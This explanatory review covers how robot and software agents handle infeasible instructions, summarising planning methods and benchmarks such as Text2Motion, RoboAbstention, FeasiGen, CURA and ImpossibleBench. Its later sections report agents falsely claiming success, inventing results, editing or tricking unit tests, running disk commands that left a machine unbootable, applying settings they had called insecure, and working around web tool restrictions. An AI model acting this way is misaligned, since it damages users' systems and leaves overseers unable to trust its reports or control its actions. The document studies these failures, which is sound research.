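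SayCan's results fit this pattern. In the mock kitchen, the robot completed every instruction that needed a single skill. On the 15 longest instructions, raters approved 73% of the plans but the robot completed 47%. Longer tasks may also have involved harder skills, so compounding may not explain the whole gap.

The 60% figure depends on the steps being independent, and real steps often aren't. If a single fault, such as a misaligned camera, causes every failure, then all ten steps fail on the same occasions and the plan works 95% of the time. If no two steps ever fail on the same occasion, the ten 5% risks add up to a 50% chance that the plan fails. So if each step works 95% of the time, the plan's success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

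A further difficulty is that the way a robot carries out one step can ruin a later one. Lin, Agia and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Motion*, give the example of a robot that has to put a blue box on a rack when the box is out of reach. It can pick up a hook and pull the box closer, but only if it holds the hook in a suitable place. Suppose it has two possible grips (the numbers are again invented):

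| Grip | Picking up the hook | Pulling the box with that grip | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the hook | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| End of the hook | 95% | 90% | 86% |

When a robot has to pull a box with a hook but plans only the current step, it grips the hook by the middle and then can't reach the box. To choose a better grip, it has to account for the pull before it picks up the hook.

### Checking the whole sequence

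Roboticists were working on this problem, which they call task and motion planning, long before language models. Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to put a pot on a stove burner. A planner first writes an outline: move to the pot, pick it up, carry it, put it down. It then looks for numbers to fill in the outline, including where the robot stands, how it grips the pot, where the pot ends up and the path the arm takes. All the numbers have to fit together. If a kettle is on the burner, no set of numbers will work, so the planner has to write a new outline in which the robot moves the kettle first.

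This planning problem extends the Piano Mover's Problem by letting the mover also shift the furniture. When the planner finds an outline with numbers that fit, the plan works in the planner's model of the room.

When a motion planner finds no path, that is much weaker evidence about feasibility than when it finds one. Exact methods exist, but most practical planners either try random positions or repeatedly adjust a trial path, and neither approach can prove that a problem has no solution. Under certain conditions, the chance that a random search misses an existing solution shrinks towards zero as it runs, but failure never counts as proof. Garrett and colleagues describe a compromise in which the planner treats a failed outline as impossible for now but keeps searching in the background in case it was wrong. The planner can also look for the smallest cause of a failure. For example, if the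 pot is on a shelf that the arm can't reach, the planner can discard every outline that begins by taking the pot from there.

Text2Motion combines this kind of geometric check with a language model. The model first turns the instruction into conditions that a program can test, such as two boxes being on the rack. It then proposes several complete sequences of skills. For each sequence, a geometric planner looks for the grips, placements and pulling distances that maximise

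p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the estimated chance that a step succeeds in the situation the earlier steps would leave behind. This is how the pull gets a say in the choice of grip. Text2Motion considers only sequences whose predicted outcome meets the goal, and picks the one with the highest product. If none of them passes, it fixes one promising step and plans the rest again from there.

Lin and colleagues compared Text2Motion with step-by-step methods modelled on SayCan, using OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family on six tabletop tasks with ten random layouts each. Text2Motion succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 13% for the step-by-step methods. On long tasks, the step-by-step methods completed 50% to 80% of the subgoals but never completed the whole task more than 20% of the time. This fits the hook example, because the robot makes steady progress until it reaches a step that an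 earlier choice has ruled out. The comparison wasn't biased against the step-by-step methods, since they could retry a failed skill, while Text2Motion couldn't change its sequence once the robot had started.

Some plans passed the geometric check and still failed. Lin and colleagues also tested a simpler version that builds a single plan step by step, checking each new step against the ones before it. On the three tasks where the scene description didn't reveal whether the robot needed the hook, this version found a plan more than 90% of the time but succeeded only 40% to 60% of the time, so at least a third of the plans it accepted failed.

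A robot system can accept an infeasible plan because its learned estimate of success is far too high in an unfamiliar situation. For example, a network trained on robots that are holding a dish may give a high score to "put the dish on the table" when the gripper is empty. To address this, Lin and colleagues trained several networks separately and rejected any plan on which the networks' estimates differed too much.

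### Looking before deciding

A geometric check covers only the objects it has been given, and many objects in a kitchen are behind doors. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, can compare a plan with what the camera shows. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), such a model reviews the whole plan before the robot moves. It checks for blocked objects, steps that contradict the image, such as opening a drawer that is already open, and steps in the wrong order, such as closing a container before anything is put in it. *PLanAR* (2026) uses a similar check on individual grasps. If the model flags that the gripper is aimed at the wrong object or would hit something, the robot takes a closer look with a camera on its wrist and plans again.

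Tanaka, Stephenson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models*, make looking a separate stage. Given an instruction such as "make chicken soup", the vision-language model first decides where to look, and the robot opens doors and lifts objects out of the way. It can't cook or do anything else irreversible at this stage. The model then goes through the images and chooses one of three options:

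- proceed, if what it has seen supports a complete plan;
- search further, if something is missing and there are still places worth checking;
- halt, if a requirement is still unmet and there is no reason to expect more searching to help.

If it proceeds, the model writes the cooking steps, and a task and motion planner works out the movements for each one. When the planner can't find a way to do a step, the robot goes back to searching, and the model receives the details of the failure.

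Tanaka and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with a chicken leg in the fridge, salt and pepper on opposite sides of a cabinet, and all the doors initially closed. The three instructions asked for chicken soup, chicken soup with salt and pepper, and chicken soup with salt, pepper and carrot, although there was no carrot. They compared the method with two alternatives without a separate looking stage. One had no option to halt, and the other was prompted to explore and to halt if the task was impossible. They ran each method 20 times per instruction with each of two models.

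| Method and model | Soup with salt and pepper: completed | Soup: completed | Soup with carrot: correctly halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt option, GPT-5.5 | 70% | 15% | not tested |
| Told to explore and halt, GPT-5.5 | 65% | 55% | 15% |
| Separate looking stage, GPT-5.5 | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| No halt option, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55% | 0% | not tested |
| Told to explore and halt, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 5% | 25% |
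| Separate looking stage, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 35% | 80% |

The separate stage made the clearest difference when the carrot was missing. A halt counted as correct only if the robot had first looked in all four places where the carrot might have been. With the same two models, the separate stage raised correct halts from 8 of 40 to 35 of 40. GPT-5.5 tried to act on the nonexistent carrot about five times per run with only the prompt, and never with the separate stage.

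The method halted wrongly only once in the 80 runs where the soup was possible, so constant halting doesn't explain this result. The prompted version halted wrongly four times. The chicken, salt and pepper were all out of sight at the start of these runs, so a robot that gave up whenever it couldn't see an ingredient would have failed them.

The results for plain chicken soup are harder to interpret because Tanaka and colleagues counted the soup as complete only if it contained salt and pepper, which the instruction didn't mention. The score therefore partly measures whether the model inferred the intended recipe. The runs still show how a search can end too early. Gemini 3.5 Flash usually opened the left side of the cabinet first, found the salt, and sometimes treated the whole cabinet as searched when the pepper was on the right.

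For the instruction that named salt and pepper, GPT-5.5's gain over the version without a halt option was only two runs in 20, which could easily be chance. The experiments also tested only one kind of impossible task, in which an ingredient was missing. Tests with a wider range of impossible tasks show how often models accept such instructions without a separate stage like this one.

### Where the checks go wrong

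All of these checks need an accurate description of the scene, and most of the experiments supplied one. Ahn and colleagues assumed the robot knew where every object was, and Tanaka and colleagues assumed the robot identified every visible object without error. The basic form of task and motion planning assumes that objects are rigid and have known shapes. Real robots have to work with estimates. Gao and colleagues imagine a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. Its estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the arm may have moved too late, and the missed grasp alone isn't enough to tell which.

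A robot can learn how an object responds to force by giving it a small push, but reaching for the object may block the camera's view of it. Some task and motion planners therefore track what the robot knows as well as where things are, and choose some actions to gain information.

The checks also rely on a model of what each skill does. SayCan could give a high score to a skill that then failed, and it had no easy way to react. Written rules can be wrong in the same way. In *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026), a vision-language model writes the planning rules in PDDL after seeing one demonstration of a task, and the robot then tries the resulting plan. If the plan has the robot pick up an apple while its gripper is full, the attempt fails, and the model uses the failure to correct the rules. In simulation, this approach succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative,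 in which a vision-language model did the planning. Failed attempts take more time on a real robot than in a simulator, and they may break something.

Finally, a check can go out of date if the room changes after the robot looks. Someone may move the cup while the robot is working out how to reach it. SayCan takes a new image before each skill, and Text2Motion recalculates the remaining grips and movements after each skill, though it keeps the same sequence of skills. *Towards Agentic Robots* describes planning as continuing throughout the task, with the robot revising the plan when an object moves or an action fails. Revising the plan helps only if the robot can still recover. Gao and colleagues point out that a failed step can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue with the original plan, so a check before acting matters most for steps that the robot can't undo.

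## Can models recognise an instruction that is physically impossible?

A missing object, like the carrot in the soup experiment, is only one reason an instruction can fail. Someone may ask a robot to put a keyboard inside a cup, say whether an orange smells bad, or hand over a block without touching it. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as given. The best of the six main models declined or asked for clarification on 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robots' actions, did so on 16.5%.

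The test, RoboAbstention, came out in May 2026, so it doesn't cover the strongest current models. It also contains no instruction that a robot could simply carry out, so a high score doesn't show that a model can recognise when it should go ahead.

### Eight kinds of bad instruction

Yeke and colleagues took 250 photographs from each of five robotics datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the objects in each photograph with their sizes, positions and states (such as open or closed), and also named some ordinary objects that weren't there. The researchers then used fixed rules to find problems in these lists. For example, if a scene had two red bowls, "pick up the red bowl" was ambiguous. They used 171 sentence templates to turn the results into instructions, with at most one instruction of each kind per photograph.

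GPT-5.4 Mini read each model's response and classified it as acting or abstaining. In a check of 200 responses, 97.5% of its classifications matched the label that four people had agreed on, so this part of the scoring is probably sound. The instructions are less certain to be sound, because the rules carry over any mistake in Claude's description of the scene.

The percentages below are abstention rates. The averages come from the published counts for the six main models, which also include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 27B and Llama 4 Maverick.

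| What is wrong | Example | Instructions | Six-model average | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object is missing | "Give me the rubber duck" | 1,250 | 41.3% | 75.2% | 31.7% |
| Requirements conflict | Hand over a block without touching it | 837 | 23.7% | 36.3% | 16.6% |
| Robot lacks the ability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 1,067 | 17.9% | 44.8% | 19.6% |
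| Physically impossible | Put a keyboard inside a cup | 50 | 9.3% | 26.0% | 6.0% |
| Depends on the user's taste | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 | 25.0% | 31.8% | 60.3% |
| Too vague | "Move that over there" | 1,246 | 12.0% | 20.5% | 2.6% |
| Already done | Turn off a monitor that is off | 957 | 11.6% | 28.5% | 7.0% |
| Several objects fit | Move "the wooden block" when there are several | 420 | 2.6% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
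| All | | 6,069 | 20.5% | 39.0% | 16.5% |

Only the first four kinds are infeasible tasks. The others call for asking the user a question or doing nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 54% of the infeasible tasks, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on 23% and GPT-5.4 on 15%.

Some of the recorded failures are debatable. A person told to move "the wooden block" might reasonably move the nearest one. GPT-5.4 Mini sorted GPT-5.4's failures by cause, and in 287 of them GPT-5.4 had proposed to look for a missing object and then use it. In the soup experiment, a robot had to search before it could halt. The 430 cases in which GPT-5.4 invented an object, such as a red card it described picking up and handing over, are harder to excuse.

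The test's evidence is weakest on physical impossibility. All 50 instructions in that category pair an object with a container that is too small for it, so none tests whether a model recognises that something is out of reach, too heavy to lift or impossible to balance. With so few items, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 26% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 40%. GPT-5.4 abstained on one of the 50, and no model in the main comparison abstained on more than 13, so abstention rates are clearly low, though the models' ranking is uncertain.

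### More reasoning, less abstaining

Yeke and colleagues also varied how long GPT-5.4 Mini reasoned before answering. With no reasoning, it abstained on 14.2% of the instructions, compared with 14.8% at the low setting, 11.6% at medium and 9.8% at high. They suggest that more reasoning helps a model construct a workaround when it should stop.

The breakdown by category narrows that claim. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained 267 fewer times with high reasoning than with none, and missing objects and vague instructions accounted for 260 of that drop. Its abstention rate on conflicting requirements barely changed (16.8% to 17.2%). It abstained on none of the 50 physically impossible instructions without reasoning and on four with high reasoning. On tasks the robot lacked the ability to do, the rate rose from 25.6% without reasoning to 40.9% with low reasoning, then fell to 24.7% with high reasoning. So reasoning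 made the model more willing to fill gaps in a request, but there is little sign that it made the model worse at noticing when something can't be done.

### What changes when the prompt allows abstaining

The default prompt described the robot's abilities and asked the model what it would do to complete the task, but didn't mention declining. Yeke and colleagues also tried three other prompts on 1,000 of the instructions, each of which told the model that abstaining was valid and expected.

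| Prompt | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| With worked examples, including one of each kind of fault | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| With a written policy on when to abstain | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| With both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The models hadn't changed, so much of the original failure probably came from their readiness to act rather than an inability to see the problem. If a model couldn't tell whether a rubber duck was in the picture, permission to say so would help little.

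Claude Sonnet 4.6 could also extract the relevant facts when asked for them, but often didn't use them when asked to act. It had itself named the absent objects while describing the photographs, yet as a planner with the default prompt, it went ahead with 508 of the 1,250 instructions involving them. It also went ahead with 48 of the 50 instructions to put something in a container that was too small, although the rules had derived those instructions from its own size labels.

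The jump still overstates the effect of permission alone. The written policy named all eight kinds of fault, so the models had a checklist that matched the test. An ordinary user wouldn't know in advance which faults to list.

A second explanation is that the models refused more often overall, which RoboAbstention can't penalise. One of the worked examples showed a task that the robot should carry out, but Yeke and colleagues didn't measure how often the new prompts caused false rejections. In HERA's paired tests, a similar instruction produced a much smaller gain in correct stops, and the loss in completed tasks was nearly as large as that gain.

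The remaining failures also suggest that lack of permission wasn't the only problem. With both additions, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 came close to a perfect score, reaching 100% on the physically impossible instructions and 99% on the conflicting ones. If the 1,000 instructions were a proportional sample, though, only about eight were physically impossible. GPT-5.4 Mini was much less even, with rates from 50% to 97% in most categories when given the written policy alone. If it had only needed permission, it should have improved to nearly the same level in every category. Some of its errors therefore probably came from misreading the picture or misjudging what the robot could do.

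### Seeing what an action needs

Asking a model what must be true before an action can happen tests for the second kind of error more directly. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, did this with video clips, mostly filmed from the point of view of someone doing a task. Three of their twelve sets of questions cover physical prerequisites, and each has 100 four-choice questions. One set covers spatial conditions, such as whether two objects are touching or there is enough room. Another covers what an object allows, such as whether it can be opened or can support a weight. The third combines the two, with questions about why the action is physically possible at that moment.

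| Model | Spatial conditions | Object properties | Why the action is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42% | 47% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 45% | 39% |
| Causal Planner (small model trained for these tasks) | 45% | 46% | 53% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A model that scores 50% knew about a third of the answers, assuming it guessed blindly on the rest. Ten experts who had helped to design the tasks averaged 87% across the three sets. Other people might do worse, but the gap is large. Without the video, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 24%, so the questions can't be answered from their wording alone.

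These scores don't show that GPT-6 Astra would accept half of all impossible actions. Each action was being carried out in the video, so the model had to identify why it was possible, not judge whether it was. Lu and colleagues also selected difficult questions with plausible wrong options. A model could recognise that a closed jar can't be filled and still pick the wrong description of what made the filling possible. Even so, a model that often can't identify the conditions an action depends on will probably have trouble noticing when one is missing.

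### When refusing everything doesn't work

Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RationalVLA*, designed a test on which a robot that always refuses would score zero. A simulated arm receives one defective instruction and then five ordinary ones, and only the ordinary ones are scored. Acting on the defective instruction can still lower the score by disturbing the scene. When the researchers asked one robot model to lift an orange block that didn't exist, it picked up a red block and put it in a cabinet. It then failed the next task, which was to lift the red block from the table.

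They wrote most of the defective instructions by changing words in ordinary ones, so that "go push the blue block" became "go push the orange block". The set has 14,412 instructions, of which 159 are for testing. Few of the instructions are physically impossible in the sense of the keyboard and the cup. Even the "physical" category covers objects of a shape or size that isn't in the scene. The closest category is "motion", with 26 test instructions for movements that the arm can't make.

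Song and colleagues trained a model, RationalVLA, to output either a signal to act, which guides the arm's controller, or a signal to reject the instruction. They compared it with an existing controller, which they tested both alone and with GPT-4o screening the instructions first. The scores are the average number of ordinary tasks completed in a row, out of five, all worded in ways the systems hadn't seen in training.

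| System | No defective instruction | After a defective instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| Controller with GPT-4o screening | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| RationalVLA | 2.48 | 2.26 |

RationalVLA finished well ahead because it was better at following unfamiliar wording, not because it was better at rejecting instructions. Its lead over the GPT-4o system was 1.06 tasks without a defective instruction and 0.96 with one. GPT-4o's screening removed most of the harm that the defective instruction did to the controller. The 1.42 for the screened system appears to be carried over from the controller alone, which assumes that GPT-4o never rejected a valid instruction. RationalVLA's runs were shortest with the "motion" defects, so instructions close to real physical impossibility were also the hardest for it.

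Song and colleagues also tried three sequences on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts at each. In one, the robot had to recognise that a watermelon was out of reach and then stack two bowls. RationalVLA succeeded in 90% of these attempts, the same as when it only had to stack the bowls. The system with GPT-4o screening succeeded in 5%. This is one of the few tests in which an instruction was impossible because the object was out of reach, but it used only one object in one arrangement.

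Real photographs with human-written labels are less common. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark* (Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei, 2026) contains 258 Persian instructions for scenes in homes and offices. Thirteen are infeasible, and five of those are in the 99-item test set. A model scores zero if it gives a plan for an infeasible task or declares a feasible task impossible.

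The October 2026 paper reports no separate accuracy for infeasible tasks, but it does analyse the 12 worst outputs from the best system, which used the open model Gemma 3 27B. Three of these missed an infeasibility, such as a bag too small for the laptop, so the system failed on at least three of the five infeasible tasks. It also rejected at least two of the 94 feasible tasks as impossible, in one case because it couldn't identify which of two objects the user meant. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, but missing three of them fits the weak results on RoboAbstention.

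A single missing step can also make a plan infeasible. In one photograph, a red bowl lay upside down, and the instruction was to pour jam into it. Gemma 3 27B's plan left out turning the bowl over. Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Pro included that step before pouring. A judge that saw only Gemma 3 27B's plan should reject it, but shouldn't conclude that the task is impossible.

### Unusual plans that would work

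A judge who goes by the ordinary uses of objects will make the opposite mistake and reject some plans that would work. For example, the tip of a key can open a sealed box, though keys aren't made for that.

The MacGyver dataset (Tian and colleagues, 2024) consists of everyday problems that require using objects in unconventional ways. In one, the user has to get debris from the bottom of a deep pool with a short skimmer, a broken pool noodle, leaking goggles and a pair of long tongs. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave 100 MacGyver problems to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. They compared a plain request with a prompt that made the model list each tool's parts, work out their physical properties and check every constraint. GPT-5.2 rated the feasibility of the answers only slightly higher with the structured prompt, at 3.52 out of 5 compared with 3.44 for the plain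 request.

CreativityBench has about 14,000 problems. Each lists several objects and the properties of their parts, and the model has to choose the object and part that would solve the problem. On average, ten models chose the right object 51% of the time but the right object and part only 19% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 52% and 18%, and the open model Qwen3-32B did best with 62% and 26%. Models did worse when the required use was rarer or less natural. This gives some reason to expect models to wrongly reject unusual plans, since a model that fails to find a use may also judge it unworkable when someone else proposes it.

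These scores probably understate how many workable ideas the models proposed, because each problem has one official solution and any other solution counts as wrong, even if it would work. GPT-5.2 generated the problems, and a language model compared each official solution with alternatives to check that it was the most reasonable. When a model chose the official object and part, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated the proposed use. The ratings averaged 3.59 out of 5 for feasibility and 3.20 for how well the answer relied on the object's properties. Qian and colleagues say they chose Gemini for its cost and its ability to follow instructions, neither of which shows that it can judge accurately what would work.

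Model judges have an even larger effect in *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which turns 307 MacGyver problems into conversations. The model proposes a plan for a household task, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. If the plan breaks a hidden constraint, the benchmark reveals that constraint and the model has to try again. It may first reveal that there is no iron in the house, and then that the user is worried about very hot tools. As the constraints add up, they rule out the obvious plans and leave increasingly unusual ones.

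A final plan succeeds only if it respects every constraint and averages at least 4 out of 5 from three model judges on each of four scales, including physical plausibility. GPT-5 succeeded on 67.75% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 34.5%. GPT-5's lead came entirely from the judges' ratings, since Gemini respected all the constraints slightly more often, on 91.2% of tasks compared with 89.6% for GPT-5.

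Liu and colleagues report that the judges' ratings were consistent with those of human annotators. Lu and colleagues checked a model judge in more detail on their own open-ended questions, some of which ask for a faulty plan to be repaired. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 900 answers. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.835 with the average of three experts' scores, but were about three points out of 100 too high. One recurring disagreement was over repairs that left out a physical condition the plan needed.

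Agreement with people is also weaker evidence when a plan is unusual, because people reading a description may doubt a trick that would work. In AdaPlanBench, the judges rated plans as less physically plausible as constraints accumulated. The models may have run out of workable ideas, or the judges may have marked down workable ideas for being odd. Someone would have to try the plans to find out.

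## Do software agents stop when a task cannot be done, and what harm follows when they do not?

A software agent can often test an unusual plan within seconds by running a command, and if it gets an error, it can try something else. Persistence is therefore useful, but it can also lead an agent to continue a hopeless task or make an unfinished one look finished. In tests from 2025 and 2026, agents often did both, even when instructed to stop.

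### Removing the tools a task needs

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (May 2026) introduced FeasiGen, which turns solvable tasks into infeasible ones. It starts with 2,327 tasks from four existing tests, in which the agent has a fixed list of tools such as a dictionary or a product search. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each task, and FeasiGen records the tools that each successful run used. It then removes the tools that all of those runs used. For example, if one agent booked a trip with a flight search, a calendar and a payment service, and another used a flight search, a map and a payment service, FeasiGen would remove the flight search and the payment service.

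This produced 1,036 tasks. A tool that every successful run used isn't always necessary, so two people checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, another available tool could do the same job, such as a wiki search in place of the dictionary. In two more, the user's request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up.

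The prompt told each model to check first whether its tools were sufficient, and to reply "STOP" if they weren't. It also prohibited workarounds and answers from memory. The table shows six of the nine models. The other three had false acceptance rates between 48.9% and 61.1%.

| Model | False acceptances, average of four tests | False acceptances, *τ*-bench only | Original tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
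| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 35.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 25.2% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 67.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 93.5% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 86.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 97.2% | 57.9% |

Most models did worst on *τ*-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Its tasks involve longer chains of tool calls, which may make a missing tool harder to notice at the start.

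The study doesn't report how often models wrongly stopped on feasible tasks. Its combined score for feasible and infeasible tasks doesn't separate needless stops from failed attempts. The two models with the fewest false acceptances, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, also completed the fewest original tasks. They may have stopped too readily or just been worse at using the tools.

Reasoning before answering cut false acceptances by 14.6 percentage points for two mid-sized Qwen models, but raised them from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest. With reasoning, the largest model tended to suggest outside services the user could try, instead of simply saying that the tool was missing, as it did without reasoning. The scoring counted this as a failure to stop, though some users would prefer the suggestion.

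### One agent to plan, another to act

The study also split the work between a planner, which breaks the task down before any tool is called, and an executor, which carries it out. It reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an average false acceptance rate of 54.6% over the four tests when working alone, and 17.5% when carrying out plans by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 alone had a rate of 23.5%, so about 31 of the 37 percentage points could come simply from giving the decision to a more cautious model.

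Some models became much stricter when they only had to plan, which is better evidence for splitting the work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell from 54.6% when it worked alone to 7.3% when it planned for GPT-5.5, and Qwen3.5-122B's fell from 57.8% to 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. A planner has to list what a task requires, which may expose a missing tool before the agent starts work.

The study did not test these pairs on feasible tasks. Its combined score for each pair uses the executor's success rate when working alone, which assumes that the planner never blocks a feasible task. The 2.6% rate may therefore just reflect a planner that rejects too many tasks.

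### A check before touching the desktop

OSWorld tests agents on a working Ubuntu desktop with ordinary applications, and 27 of the 361 tasks in its current version are infeasible. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on all 361 tasks, having it first check whether each was feasible. During this check, the agent could read files, inspect windows and search the web, but couldn't change anything. At this stage, it refused 20 of the 27 infeasible tasks and none of the 334 feasible ones.

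This is the best result here for a judge of software tasks, because refusing too much can't explain it. But it is based on only 27 infeasible tasks, so the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 87%.

After the check, the agent was much worse at admitting failure. It did not fully solve 71 tasks, but it claimed success at the end of 64 of them. It had a command for declaring failure but never used it in roughly 9,100 calls. In one failed run, it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported it done. At most seven of the 71 failures could have been infeasible tasks that the check missed, so most of the false reports were about feasible tasks.

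The same model, qwen3.7-plus, could often identify an infeasible task when it only had to check for one, but while acting it didn't report even the failures it had detected. The kitchen robot in the soup experiment also halted correctly far more often when looking was a separate stage.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues had also found that chatbots recognised more infeasible requests when asked than they refused unprompted. Some of the 1,898 requests called for physical work, such as changing a car tyre. Others called for using websites, handling images or sound, or having personal experiences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on examples that always contain an answer teaches a model to produce one.

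### Wasted effort and invented results

The mildest harm from continuing an impossible task is wasted work. In the FeasiGen tests, GPT-5.5 used about 1,300 tokens when it stopped correctly and 6,000 when it didn't. The nine models used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens when they failed to stop. A few thousand tokens cost very little, but an agent working for hours could waste far more. In Kumar and colleagues' desktop tests, failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones.

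A made-up result can do more damage than an obvious failure, because the user may not know that anything went wrong. People checked 100 of the FeasiGen runs in which a model had carried on, and in 91 of them the model had gone straight to a final answer without using the tools the task required. Some of those answers may have been right, since a model can define a common word without a dictionary and may remember answers from public tests. The study describes all such runs as correct completions, but its count for each model equals the number of times that model failed to stop (223 for GPT-5.5), so the counts don't show how many answers were correct.

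False reports of success are better documented. The desktop agent claimed success 331 times and was right 267 times, or 81%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller agent, was right in 45% of its claims on the same tasks. None of these studies measured the harm that could follow when someone acts on a false report, for instance by deleting the original files after an agent says it has backed them up.

### Changes that cannot be undone

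In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied blind goal-directedness, their term for a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They wrote 90 desktop tasks. In 30, the context makes a harmless-looking request harmful; in another 30, the request is ambiguous; and in the remaining 30, the goal is contradictory or infeasible. They used o4-mini to label each run by whether the agent had set out to do the undesired thing and whether it had fully carried it out. On the 48 runs that people also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs 93.75% of the time.

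The nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, set out to do the undesired thing in 80.8% of runs. For contradictory and infeasible goals, the rate was 87.4%. GPT-5's rate on these goals was 96.6%, and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest at 70.0%. Agents fully carried out only 28.9% of the tasks with such goals, mainly because nearly half of those tasks couldn't be completed.

One infeasible task was to create a 20,000 GB swap partition, which is disk space used as extra memory, on a 54 GB disk. After failing in the graphical interface, agents turned to commands that edit the disk's layout directly, and sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start. The "fully carried out" score probably doesn't reflect this damage, since no agent could create the partition.

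Some agents recognized the problem but continued. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the partition was unsafe and unrealistic, then decided to go ahead because the user had asked for it. In another task, the user wanted to protect confidential files by giving everyone permission to read and change them. o4-mini pointed out that this was insecure and named a safer setting, but then applied the insecure one.

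Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour, so these rates don't measure how often agents behave this way in normal use. Telling agents to consider feasibility and safety and to reflect before each step reduced Claude Opus 4's overall rate from 63.3% to 21.1% and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%. The study included no ordinary tasks, so it didn't test whether those instructions also caused needless refusals.

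The unbootable machine is direct evidence that pursuing an infeasible goal can cause lasting damage, but the study doesn't report how often such damage occurred. More ordinary examples are hypothetical. An agent might buy a non-refundable flight before discovering that the required hotel doesn't exist, or move half of a company's records before finding that the new database can't store the rest. In both cases the harm depends on the order of the steps, and the agent could avoid it by checking feasibility first.

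### Cheating on an impossible test

Programmers often give a coding agent unit tests, which are short programs that check the code's results. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes these tests so that they contradict the written task. One version alters a single expected result. Another keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so a function might have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. Code that follows the written task cannot pass the changed tests, so an agent that passes them must have cheated.

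The main experiments used 349 SWE-bench tasks, which involve fixing bugs from real software projects. Agents had instructions to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of shorter programming problems with one altered result.

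Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 used a wider range of tricks. In one case, it wrote a value that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory checks would both pass. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once made its program count how often the test had called it and give a different answer the second time.

Much of GPT-5's cheating seems to have happened because it had no way to stop. In the main setup, the instructions told it to stop, but nothing it wrote would end the task, and each failed submission brought another error report. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents a phrase that ended the attempt and called for human help, GPT-5's cheating on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Offering a way to stop doesn't always help, since Kumar and colleagues' desktop agent could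 declare failure but never did.

Prompt wording made a large difference on the shorter problems. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one of the looser prompts and 1% under the strictest. On the bug-fixing tasks, a similar change only reduced its cheating from 66% to 54%. Making the test files read-only helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them, but it couldn't prevent cheating within the program itself. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but made agents worse at the original tasks.

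### Workarounds on real websites

Similar behaviour has reached systems outside the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from October and earlier in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, it reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round its web tool's limits. In a different kind of case, it submitted a sensitive form that it shouldn't have.

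Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company didn't say how many incidents it had found or how many records it had reviewed, so the report shows that such workarounds happen, but not how often. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch these workarounds.

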